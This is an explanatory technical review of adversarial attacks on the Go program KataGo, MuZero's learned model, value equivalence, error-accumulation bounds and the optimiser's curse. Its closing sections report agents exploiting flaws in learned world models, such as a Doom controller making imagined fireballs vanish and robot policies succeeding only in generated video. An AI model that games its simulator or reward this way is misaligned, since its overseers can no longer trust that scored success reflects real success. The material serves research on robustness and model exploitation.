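In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games at low visit counts, but it regained much of its success after further training against the updated KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences.

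In one experiment, a defender and an attacker were trained in turn for nine rounds, each against the latest version of the other. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds but not the last one, which was trained with 26% as much computation as the defender. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

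The other defence used a different kind of network. Wu had proposed that KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, may have learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of the best human players but still lost to attacks that used rings. Even the original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

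The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each version. The 27% KataGo result in the fifth row comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Version under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with ring positions in training, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
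| Same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with further training positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack depends on a rule that KataGo has in exact form. Most versions of Go forbid any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, which prevents endless repetition. *Beyond the Board* (2024) describes how the adversary gets KataGo to give up two stones for nothing. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but the move is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position. The adversary uses the free turn to rescue a large group. KataGo's network had trained under this rule and receives a list of the moves the rule forbids, but it still misjudged the exchange two moves earlier.

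A network may still be able to learn to judge rings. Training on a particular attack makes KataGo nearly immune to that attack, and in the passing games the adversary's own network predicted the outcome accurately. But what KataGo learns from one kind of ring carries over poorly to others, even when a human player would find them equally easy. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing an opponent with the same strength and habits does little to make a program explore unusual positions. They suggest training against a more varied set of opponents. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

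The published attacks do not show whether the newest versions of KataGo are still vulnerable. The KataGo project released two strong new networks in March and April 2026, but Tseng and colleagues tested no version later than May 2024.

### How much search would be enough

With exact rules and unlimited computation, these errors in the network would delay the search but not change its final answer, because every line would eventually reach a finished game with a known result. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this kind of search converges, in the limit, to the value of the game under perfect play.

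For Go, the delay is too long to matter in practice. The game has around 10^170 legal positions. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) proves that a general form of the game, with boards of any size and a compressed record of earlier positions, is complete for exponential space. The memory needed to solve the hardest cases therefore grows exponentially with the size of the problem. This does not establish how hard the standard 19 × 19 board is to solve, but evaluations are still changing even on the small 9 × 9 board. In 2026, the *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* more than doubled the size of the first release of these collections of analysed openings. Most lines evaluated as drawn kept that evaluation, but in some variations it changed considerably.

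To avoid losing the ring, a search needs to look ahead only as far as the capture, not to the end of the game, but even that takes a lot of computation. To prove a move safe for the next eight moves, it must consider every reply by the opponent and find one good answer to each. With 250 replies at each of four turns, this makes about 3.9 billion lines. A practical search examines far fewer because it follows the network's priors and values, which the attack exploits. If the network rates the ring as safe, the moves that threaten it appear to gain nothing, so the search gives them few visits.

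More search does help. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to save the game and had chosen wrongly at 1,600 visits. It preferred a correct move in two of the ten with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000. This test is more informative than the attacker's falling win rates in the table, which may also fall because more search makes KataGo harder to predict or less likely to build a ring.

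But the adversary had learned to set deeper traps. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits per move with 25 wins by an earlier version of the adversary against KataGo with much less search. The average number of moves between the last chance to save the ring and its capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. Searching 10 million visits took more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits per move and still won 72% of 50 games against KataGo at that setting.

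Finally, the researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move, and gave it 1 billion visits to find a move that would save the game. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. A search of that size would take about 17 hours at AlphaZero's speed.

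## MuZero: what the learned model contains and how accurate it is

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to generate every position in its search tree, so when it misjudges a game, the error is in its evaluations. MuZero searches in much the same way, but a neural network generates the positions as well as evaluating them. MuZero can therefore be wrong about where a sequence of moves leads as well as about who is winning in the resulting position.

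### One imagined step at a time

Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero's model from three functions. The *representation function* $h$ turns recent observations into an *internal state* $s^0$, the root of the search tree. In Go, the observations are the last eight board positions. In Atari games, they are the last 32 screen images and the actions that led to them. The *dynamics function* $g$ takes an internal state and an action and returns a reward and the next internal state. The *prediction function* $f$ takes an internal state and returns a policy prior and a value.

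$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

Suppose MuZero is playing Ms. Pac-Man and the search examines the sequence "left, then up". The representation function computes $s^0$ from the screen. The dynamics function takes $s^0$ and "left" and returns a reward of 10 and the state $s^1$. It then takes $s^1$ and "up" and returns a reward of 0 and the state $s^2$. The prediction function estimates the value of $s^2$ at 300 further points. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997 per step, the search estimates the sequence's value as 10 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 300, or about 308 points.

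MuZero never produces a picture of the maze after these moves. For an Atari game, an internal state is a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. The total is 9,216 numbers, about 1% as many as the input screen images contain. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) classes MuZero as a planning-oriented *latent* world model. "Latent" is the usual word for states that a network constructs for itself.

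### Training over five steps

Training begins at some moment in a recorded game. MuZero computes the internal state for that moment, then applies the dynamics function five times in a row, using the five actions that it took in the real game. Researchers call this *unrolling* the model. The loss adds up the prediction errors at the start and after each step:

$$\ell = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left[ \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

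The first term compares the predicted reward $r^k$ with the observed reward $u_{t+k}$. The other two terms, as in AlphaZero's loss, compare the predicted value with a target $z_{t+k}$ and the policy prior with the search's visit shares $\pi_{t+k}$. This loss trains all three functions together.

In board games, there is no reward term, and the value target is the final result. In Atari games, the value target is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus the value that MuZero's own search found after those ten steps. An error in the model can therefore affect the targets it learns from.

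The loss contains no term for the internal states. A state can represent the maze, part of the maze or something with no simple description, as long as the predicted rewards, values and policies are accurate. The loss also covers only the actions that MuZero took, because a game record does not show what would have happened after other actions.

### What remains of the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules in three ways, and MuZero's search keeps part of one. It discards illegal moves at the root, where the environment provides the list of legal moves, but it doesn't filter them out below the root. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that this works because the network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

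The search can also continue past the end of a game. During training, MuZero treats the end of a game as a state that repeats forever, so that the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

The real game still follows the exact rules, so MuZero cannot play an illegal move, but it may choose a legal move because of a continuation that could never happen.

### Results in board games and Atari

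MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, despite using a somewhat smaller network for each node. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested both programs with longer searches in Go. Each search had taken about a tenth of a second in training, but with up to ten seconds per move, MuZero still kept pace with AlphaZero, which used a perfect model.

This is good evidence that the learned model is accurate enough for strong play in Go, but it does not measure the accuracy of the dynamics function alone, because the two programs also have different evaluations. KataGo's defeats are another reason for caution, since strong play in ordinary games can hide errors.

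In the 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of human testers. It beat the best earlier program, R2D2, in 42 games. But extra search helped much less than in Go. MuZero had trained with 50 simulations per move, and its scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and fell a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model is less accurate in Atari games. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which uses only the policy prior to choose moves, so the network had probably learned much of what the search could find.

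MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, against 4,753 for human testers and 2,061 for R2D2. Part of the reason may be that the game rarely awards points, which leaves a model that learns from rewards with little to learn from.

### Two environments with the same rewards

A model can support good plans without reproducing the environment's states. For example, suppose a robot can reach its charger by a short route through a hall or a longer route through two side rooms. It receives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 for every other step. The hall is empty in one environment, while in another it contains a vase that the robot knocks over on the way through.

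With a discount factor of 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9 and the long one 0.81 in both environments. The environments have different states, because only the second has a vase that can be whole or broken, but every policy earns the same rewards in both. A model of the empty hall therefore predicts every value in the second environment correctly. A search using this model finds the route with the highest value but does not show that the vase will break.

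Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this property an exact definition. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the *Bellman operator* computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with $v$ in place of the policy's own values and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over actions $A$ and next states $S'$:

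$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right]$$

Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every policy and function in those sets. If the set of functions includes one that is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken, the model of the empty hall is no longer value equivalent to the true model. As the sets grow, fewer models are equivalent to the true one, and with all policies and all functions only the true model remains.

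A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that the model give each policy in a chosen set its correct value. Even when the set includes every policy, many different models can meet this condition, because they can treat irrelevant features of the state in any way. The paper proves that a policy optimal in any of these models is also optimal in the environment. Optimality is judged by the reward, so anything the reward leaves out, such as the vase, counts as irrelevant.

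A good argument for building models this way is that the network doesn't have to spend its limited capacity on details that don't affect the plan. The 2020 paper shows that fitting a model to observed transitions in the usual way can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a value-equivalent model as deliberately misspecified, because it is correct about value even where it is wrong about observations.

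The drawback is that MuZero's plans are hard to read. Someone who inspects AlphaZero's search tree finds ordinary chess positions. In MuZero's tree, they can read the actions and predicted rewards, but the states between them are grids of numbers. In the robot example, an inspector would see "hall, charger, reward 1" whether or not there was a vase.

The optimality proof also requires the model to give the correct value for every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that picks one action per state. If the model is wrong about only the best policy, planning may still miss it. Grimm and colleagues show that MuZero's loss limits this kind of error under mild assumptions, but MuZero trains only on data from policies it has followed. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies models trained in MuZero's style in a much simpler setting, linear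 systems with random noise, where it may be possible to prove what such training achieves.

### When chance affects the outcome

MuZero's dynamics function returns a single next state, which causes a subtle error when the outcome is random. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* examines this error with a test problem about bears. The numbers below are invented, but the error is the same.

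Suppose a door hides a teddy bear or a grizzly, each with probability 0.5. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −1, and walking away gives 0. An agent that opens the door sees the bear before deciding whether to hug it. It hugs only teddies, so opening the door is worth 0.5 on average. But in the agent's records, the sequence "open, hug" has always ended with a reward of 1, because the agent never hugged a grizzly. A model that predicts from actions alone therefore gives that sequence a value of 1. The search can then choose to open the door over a guaranteed reward of 0.6, even though opening it is worth only 0.5.

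The model treats the agent's choice to hug as if it made the bear a teddy. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that MuZero nevertheless did surprisingly well in random environments. One reason is the policy prior, which makes the search less likely to follow the misleading branch if the agent seldom took it. In this example, MuZero would have less trouble if teddies were rarer than grizzlies.

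Stochastic MuZero, a later version, splits each step in two. The model first predicts an *afterstate*, the situation after the action but before any chance event, and then the probabilities of the possible chance events. In the puzzle game 2048, the afterstate is the board after the player slides the tiles, and the chance event is the new tile that appears. This takes five functions instead of three. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes a search tree of this kind, which alternates between decision nodes and chance nodes. Stochastic MuZero averaged about 510,000 points in 2048, which *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) calls comparable to other learning methods. Because of the extra branches, a search with the same number of simulations cannot look as far ahead.

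### Testing the model apart from the rest of MuZero

A high score is not enough to tell whether the model is value equivalent, because the policy prior and the value function also contribute to the score. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests the model more directly, in three environments without chance events, the kind for which MuZero was designed. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart; in Lunar Lander, it lands a spacecraft; and in the Atari game Breakout, it uses a paddle and ball to knock out bricks.

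The researchers took a real state and a sequence of actions, added up the discounted rewards the sequence earns in the environment, and compared this sum with the model's prediction. The difference is the *value prediction error*. It measures only the representation and dynamics functions, because it does not involve the value function.

The first test covered the easiest case, the actions that MuZero itself would choose. Predictions were very accurate one or a few steps ahead, but the error grew steadily with the number of steps, even though the test never went further ahead than the model had been unrolled in training. The model is therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data.

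He and colleagues next computed the model's error for every possible action sequence of a fixed length. In Cart Pole, where the cart can go left or right, there are 256 sequences of eight actions. The researchers ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences, and this pattern seemed to strengthen during training, probably because a better-trained agent chooses more consistently and so collects less data about the alternatives.

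Most of those unlikely sequences are poor choices, so errors about them might not matter. The researchers tested whether a model saved early in training could predict the results of the better policy that the same agent learned later. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the errors were large. In Breakout the effect was weaker, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards. It became clearer when the test covered 50 steps. Planning with an early model cannot identify a better policy if the model does not predict that the policy earns more.

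The last experiment measured how this affects planning. The researchers removed the value function from the search and estimated the value of each new state by taking random actions in the model. They ran the search with MuZero's policy prior and then with a uniform prior, which weights all actions equally, and repeated both searches with the true model.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
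|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1 million | 500,000 |
| Steps unrolled in training | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Length of the ranked sequences | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Learned model, uniform prior | Works to some extent, far below the true model | Fails completely | Fails completely |
| Learned model, MuZero's prior | Better than the prior without search | Better than the prior without search | No better than the prior without search |

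In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior did less damage with the true model than with the learned one. Extra simulations quickly made up for much of the loss with the true model, but closed the gap much more slowly with the learned model. Even with the prior, the learned model improved on MuZero's policy much less than the true model did in these two tasks. The evidence from Breakout is less clear, since the prior did not make a larger difference to the learned model than to the true one there.

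MuZero's policy prior saves computation, as AlphaZero's does. It also seems to keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate, although it was not designed to do this. In Cart Pole, the model made smaller prediction errors on the action sequences searched under MuZero's prior than on those searched under a uniform prior.

MuZero normally searches with its value function, so this experiment is a harder test than ordinary use. With its full search, MuZero played substantially better than its policy prior alone throughout training in all three environments. He et al. note that the value function may account for some of that gain. They suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by finding better plans. Their results cover one algorithm in fairly small environments, and models trained with additional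 objectives might do better.

### How much search adds after training

MuZero is strong despite these limits in its model, and Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) examined how much search contributes to that strength in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tested MuZero on eight tasks, including Ms. Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. MuZero uses search for several purposes, so they switched it off for different ones and expressed each resulting score as a share of full MuZero's score.

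A version that looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets, and never searched to choose its actions, had a median score of 46.7%. Searching deeper to compute the targets raised the score to 68.5%, and searching only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. Doing both raised it to 90.3%, even without search in the final test. Adding search during the test brought the score to 100%, but made a large difference only in 9 × 9 Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

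More search at test time did not reliably improve scores. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number, possibly because model errors accumulated. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator raised the usual score by only about two points. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception. Its score more than doubled with 625 simulations, but the simulator also contained information hidden from the player, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

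Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's tree search with *breadth-first search*, which examines all actions at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy prior. Performance dropped sharply, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, expanding each of the five available actions once and choosing the one with the highest value was much worse than following the prior without searching. The value function was apparently least reliable for actions that the agent rarely takes, so it gave some bad actions very high values.

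He et al. removed the value function and found errors in the model. Hamrick et al. found errors in the value function too, after removing the model's errors. Both kinds of error are worse for unfamiliar actions, and MuZero's usual search hides them because it mostly follows the policy prior.

The researchers also tested whether search helps in unfamiliar environments by training agents on a small set of mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and testing them on new ones. With the learned model, search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. With the simulator, search helped more and scores began to fall only at 3,125 simulations, but they remained far below what agents trained directly on the new mazes would have achieved.

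### Decoding the internal states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tried to make the internal states visible. They trained MuZero together with a *decoder*, a network that turns an internal state back into a board or screen image. They used two board games, 9 × 9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and three Atari games, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. For the Atari games, they added a *consistency* loss, which trains the model's predicted internal state to match the one that the representation function computes from the real observation. This loss comes from EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero that learns from less data.

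Boards decoded from familiar positions were accurate at first, stayed recognisable for a few unrolled steps, and were blurred by the twentieth. The Atari images were worse from the start, with the ball missing in Breakout and the ghosts blurred in Ms. Pac-Man. The Atari predictions also drifted from the real game once the model unrolled beyond the five steps used in training. In all five games, errors were generally larger for positions from early in training, which were no longer familiar to the latest network.

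The decoder changes the internal states it is used to examine, because its loss rewards states that contain the whole observation. MuZero's ordinary loss does not reward this, so an ordinary MuZero may retain less. Adding the decoder did not greatly change how well MuZero played, and Hamrick and colleagues had found the same when they trained MuZero to reconstruct observations. But the networks trained with the decoder were also smaller than the original MuZero's, and their training used at most 18 simulations per move.

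One decoded Gomoku search contained several impossible positions. In one branch a player put a stone on an occupied point, and in another White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoder produced blurred boards for these states. The predicted value still favoured Black after White's impossible five in a row, and values generally stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game. MuZero had learned that a finished game keeps its result, so these branches did little harm.

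Guei and colleagues also examined how inaccurate values affect the search. A tree search averages many values for each action, and in Go the errors partly cancelled because some predictions were too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range. The researchers point out that random errors that average zero would not stop a tree search from eventually finding the best action. This guarantee does not cover errors that tend to be too high or tend to be too low.

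In Go and Gomoku, MuZero kept improving as its search ran more simulations per move. In Pong, it already achieved the best possible score and stayed there. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, its scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

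## How model errors grow with planning depth and how search selects them

Plaat and colleagues point out that a program can plan many steps ahead accurately when it is given the rules of a game, but that planning far ahead with a learned model works only if the model is good enough. Errors accumulate along a plan because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. Separately, a search that compares many plans tends to pick one that the model overrates. The first problem gets worse with longer plans and the second with more plans, so even a one-step plan can go wrong if the search has picked it from a million candidates.

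### The simulation lemma

The standard result on accumulation is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It limits how far the value of a policy in a model can differ from its value in the true environment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\left|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat{V}^{\pi}(s)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

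$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value in the environment and $\hat{V}^{\pi}(s)$ the value in the model. $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in a predicted reward. $\epsilon_T$ is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, measured by adding the absolute differences over all possible next states. For example, if a door opens with probability 0.9 and the model predicts 0.895, the error is 0.005 for the door opening and 0.005 for it staying shut, a total of 0.01. The lemma assumes that these two limits hold for every state and policy.

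With a discount of 0.99, a transition error of 0.01 and perfect reward predictions, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5, and the largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the model values a policy at 50, its true value could be anywhere from 0.5 to 99.5.

The guarantee is weaker still, and nearly useless, for a policy that a planner chose using the model. The model may undervalue the best policy by 49.5 points and overvalue the chosen one by 49.5, so the chosen policy could be up to 99 points worse than the best, out of a possible 100.

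The bound grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the *effective horizon*, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. One factor of the horizon comes from the number of steps at which the model can mispredict the next state, and the other from the number of later rewards that each misprediction can affect. A wrong reward prediction does not change the states that follow, so the error from reward predictions grows only in proportion to the horizon.

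Lobel and Parr show that the original lemma overestimates the damage, because it keeps adding new errors even after the model has put all its probability in the wrong places. They give an example that reaches their own bound, so that bound can't be improved. In the example, a state in the true environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The model wrongly predicts a 0.005 chance per step of moving to a state that never gives any reward. The first state's true discounted value is 100, but the model's value for it is only 66.9.

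The table shows both bounds for a transition error of 0.01 and perfect reward predictions.

| Discount | Largest possible return | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the model's values are accurate to within about 5% of the largest possible return. With 0.999, the original bound is five times the largest possible error, and even the improved bound allows an error of 83%.

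### When the real error is smaller

These bounds describe the worst case, in which every error pushes the value the same way and the environment never recovers. Real errors often partly cancel, and many have no effect on the reward. The lemma also uses the model's largest error anywhere, even in states that the policy never visits. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version that uses the average error on the training data, plus a term for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was most accurate for the actions MuZero usually took.

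Prediction error also depends on whether small deviations grow or shrink over time. Suppose a model misplaces a robot's hand by 1 mm at every step, always in the same direction. If earlier errors neither grow nor shrink, the prediction is 5 cm off after 50 steps. If they shrink by 10% per step, as they might for a ball settling in a bowl, the total error never exceeds 1 cm. If they grow by 10% per step, as they might for a pole tipping over, the prediction is more than a metre off after 50 steps. The lemma does not distinguish these cases because it counts a position 1 mm away as simply the wrong state, so $\epsilon_T$ has its maximum value of 2 in all three.

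*SmallWorlds* (2025) measured several of these patterns. The error of one model, MoSim, started low but then grew exponentially, probably because MoSim predicts each state from the previous one alone. The errors of three other models changed much less as they predicted further ahead. In a task with a spinning object, errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

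### Long predictions in current world models

Current models differ widely in how far ahead they can predict. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) tested three latent models on a Franka robot arm that was not in their training data. Each model received the real starting state and the arm's actions, then predicted the following states from its own earlier predictions. The table gives their accuracy as R², where 1 is perfect and a negative number is worse than always predicting the average.

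| Steps ahead | A-JEPA | LeWM | PLDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.54 | −1.79 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.43 | −5.64 |

A-JEPA stayed above 0.90 even at 20 steps. PLDM's results varied so much, with a spread of about 5 at eight steps, that the exact values mean little, but its predictions had clearly become useless.

Predicting in fewer, longer steps can reduce error growth. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared two models trained on DROID, a collection of robot recordings. The model that predicted in short steps was more accurate up to about one second ahead. Beyond about 1.5 seconds, the model that predicted the whole interval in one step was more accurate, because it did not build on its own errors.

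Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent, has a world model that generates Minecraft video frame by frame in response to mouse and keyboard actions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) report that a human player attempted 16 tasks inside this model, such as building a wall and riding a boat, and completed 14. The same test in the best earlier model resulted in five completed tasks, partly because that model generated large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. Dreamer 4's network predicts each clean frame directly because the usual training target leaves small errors that build up in long videos. The system also adds a little noise to past frames so the model can tolerate flaws in its own output. But the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change without cause.

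A related technique appears in *WorldPlanner* (2025), which runs Monte Carlo tree search over a learned visual model of a robot's surroundings. At each step, the model pulls its prediction back towards realistic images, which keeps long predictions from degrading into noise. They can still be wrong, because a realistic image may show something that would not have happened. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several methods reduce accumulated error but none eliminates it. It describes the problem as especially severe where objects touch, since a tiny difference in position can decide whether a gripper catches or misses an object.

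A long plan can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested planners on 16 simulated robot tasks. A planner imagined five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the robot closest to a target. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator, which makes no errors, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was 40%. The fault lay in how the planner scored its plans. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the target before it can grasp an object, and a planner that looks only five steps ahead scores that move as lost progress.

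For these tasks, planning further ahead was worth the extra prediction error. The learned model's predictions still distinguished an expert's actions from random ones over 30 steps, although it was trained with only five. A predictor 81 times larger did not extend the range of the five-step planner.

### The optimiser's curse

Selection causes trouble even when plans are short and the model is right on average. Suppose every plan is truly worth 0 and the model's estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. For any plan chosen in advance, the expected error is zero. But a search chooses the plan with the highest estimate, and that estimate rises with the number of plans:

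| Plans compared | Average estimate for the chosen plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 0 |

More search raises the chosen plan's estimated value without improving the plan. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing this effect as the *optimizer's curse*. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which implies here that the average of the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest average estimate. The paper also relates the curse to overfitting, in which a network fits accidental features of its training data.

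In this example, the curse only makes the forecast inaccurate, because all the plans are equally good. It does real harm if the model is more reliable about some plans than others. If we add one familiar plan that is truly worth 1, and the model estimates its value correctly, a search that compares it with ten of the worthless plans selects a worthless one about 82% of the time. With 100 worthless plans, it almost always does. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) proves that always choosing the highest estimate can be worse than the best possible method by an unlimited factor, even if the errors average zero.

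More search can still find a better plan when plans differ in true value, but the plan's estimated value then exceeds its true value by more. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking plan out of 100 has an average estimate of 3.5 and an average true value of 1.8. Out of 10,000, the averages are 5.4 and 2.7.

These calculations assume independent errors, which is rarely true of real plans. Ten thousand slight variations of one plan share most of their errors, so the search has far fewer chances to find a large one. But many planners keep refining the plans with the best estimates instead of sampling blindly, and this refinement can lead them straight towards an error.

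If the transition model is exact, the search has no transition errors to select. It can still select errors in a learned evaluation, as KataGo's defeats show, unless it follows each line to a known result.

### An agent trained inside its own model

A well-known early example comes from *World Models*, a 2018 paper by Ha and Schmidhuber. They trained an agent for a level of the shooting game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room. The agent scores one point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a world model on them. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside the model and tested it in the real game.

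In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting. In some imagined games, a fireball began to form and the agent made it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in Doom itself. The model made these mistakes in situations its training data did not cover, and the controller could find them easily because it had direct access to the model's internal states.

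Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust the model's randomness with a setting called *temperature*. The table gives the average score and its standard deviation inside the model and in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
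| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent scored almost perfectly in the model but slightly worse than random play in the real game. The model's monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the agent did, so almost any behaviour would have scored well and the agent had nothing to learn from. Selection was therefore not the only cause of the gap. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and its small errors were too unreliable to exploit. The agent scored higher in the real game than in the model. Too much randomness made the model so hard that the agent learned less.

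### How common such errors are

*Model exploitation* occurs when a planner chooses a plan because the model overrates it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true environment. The paper proves that practically every imperfect model is exploitable if the planner can vary its policies freely. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as the environment does, and cases where all policies are equally good.

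In the proof, a small change in a policy's action probabilities changes its value in both the environment and the model. Unless the two values always rise and fall together, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The model then ranks the policies before and after that change in the wrong order. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies does not remove the problem.

The theorem says only that a wrongly ranked pair exists. The difference between the two policies may be tiny, and a planner may never come across them. The paper therefore also considers larger reversals, in which the model and the environment each prefer their own favourite by more than $\varepsilon$. For rewards between 0 and 1, such a reversal is impossible if the effective horizon satisfies

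$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, which is half of the $\epsilon_T$ in the simulation lemma. In the earlier example, $\epsilon_T = 0.01$, so $\delta = 0.005$. With that error, we can rule out reversals larger than 1 only for horizons up to about 15 steps, which corresponds to a discount of 0.93. A horizon of 100 steps would need a $\delta$ of about 0.0001, which means a model roughly 50 times more accurate.

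### Robots trained in imagined video

Training robots in the world is slow and can be dangerous, so researchers increasingly use video models as simulators. The robot's policy proposes actions, the model generates a video of the result, and a reward model judges whether the robot succeeded. Policies that exploit the video model's errors are now a routine problem. *WoVR* (2026) shows a grasp that succeeds in the generated video but fails when the robot carries out the same actions. Training on such videos rewards the policy for finding errors in the model, and *HaWMPO* (2026) reports that the videos can also make training unstable.

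*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a policy trained to pick up a box with a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose because this made the simulated box jump into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot, recorded the failures and used the recordings to correct the model.

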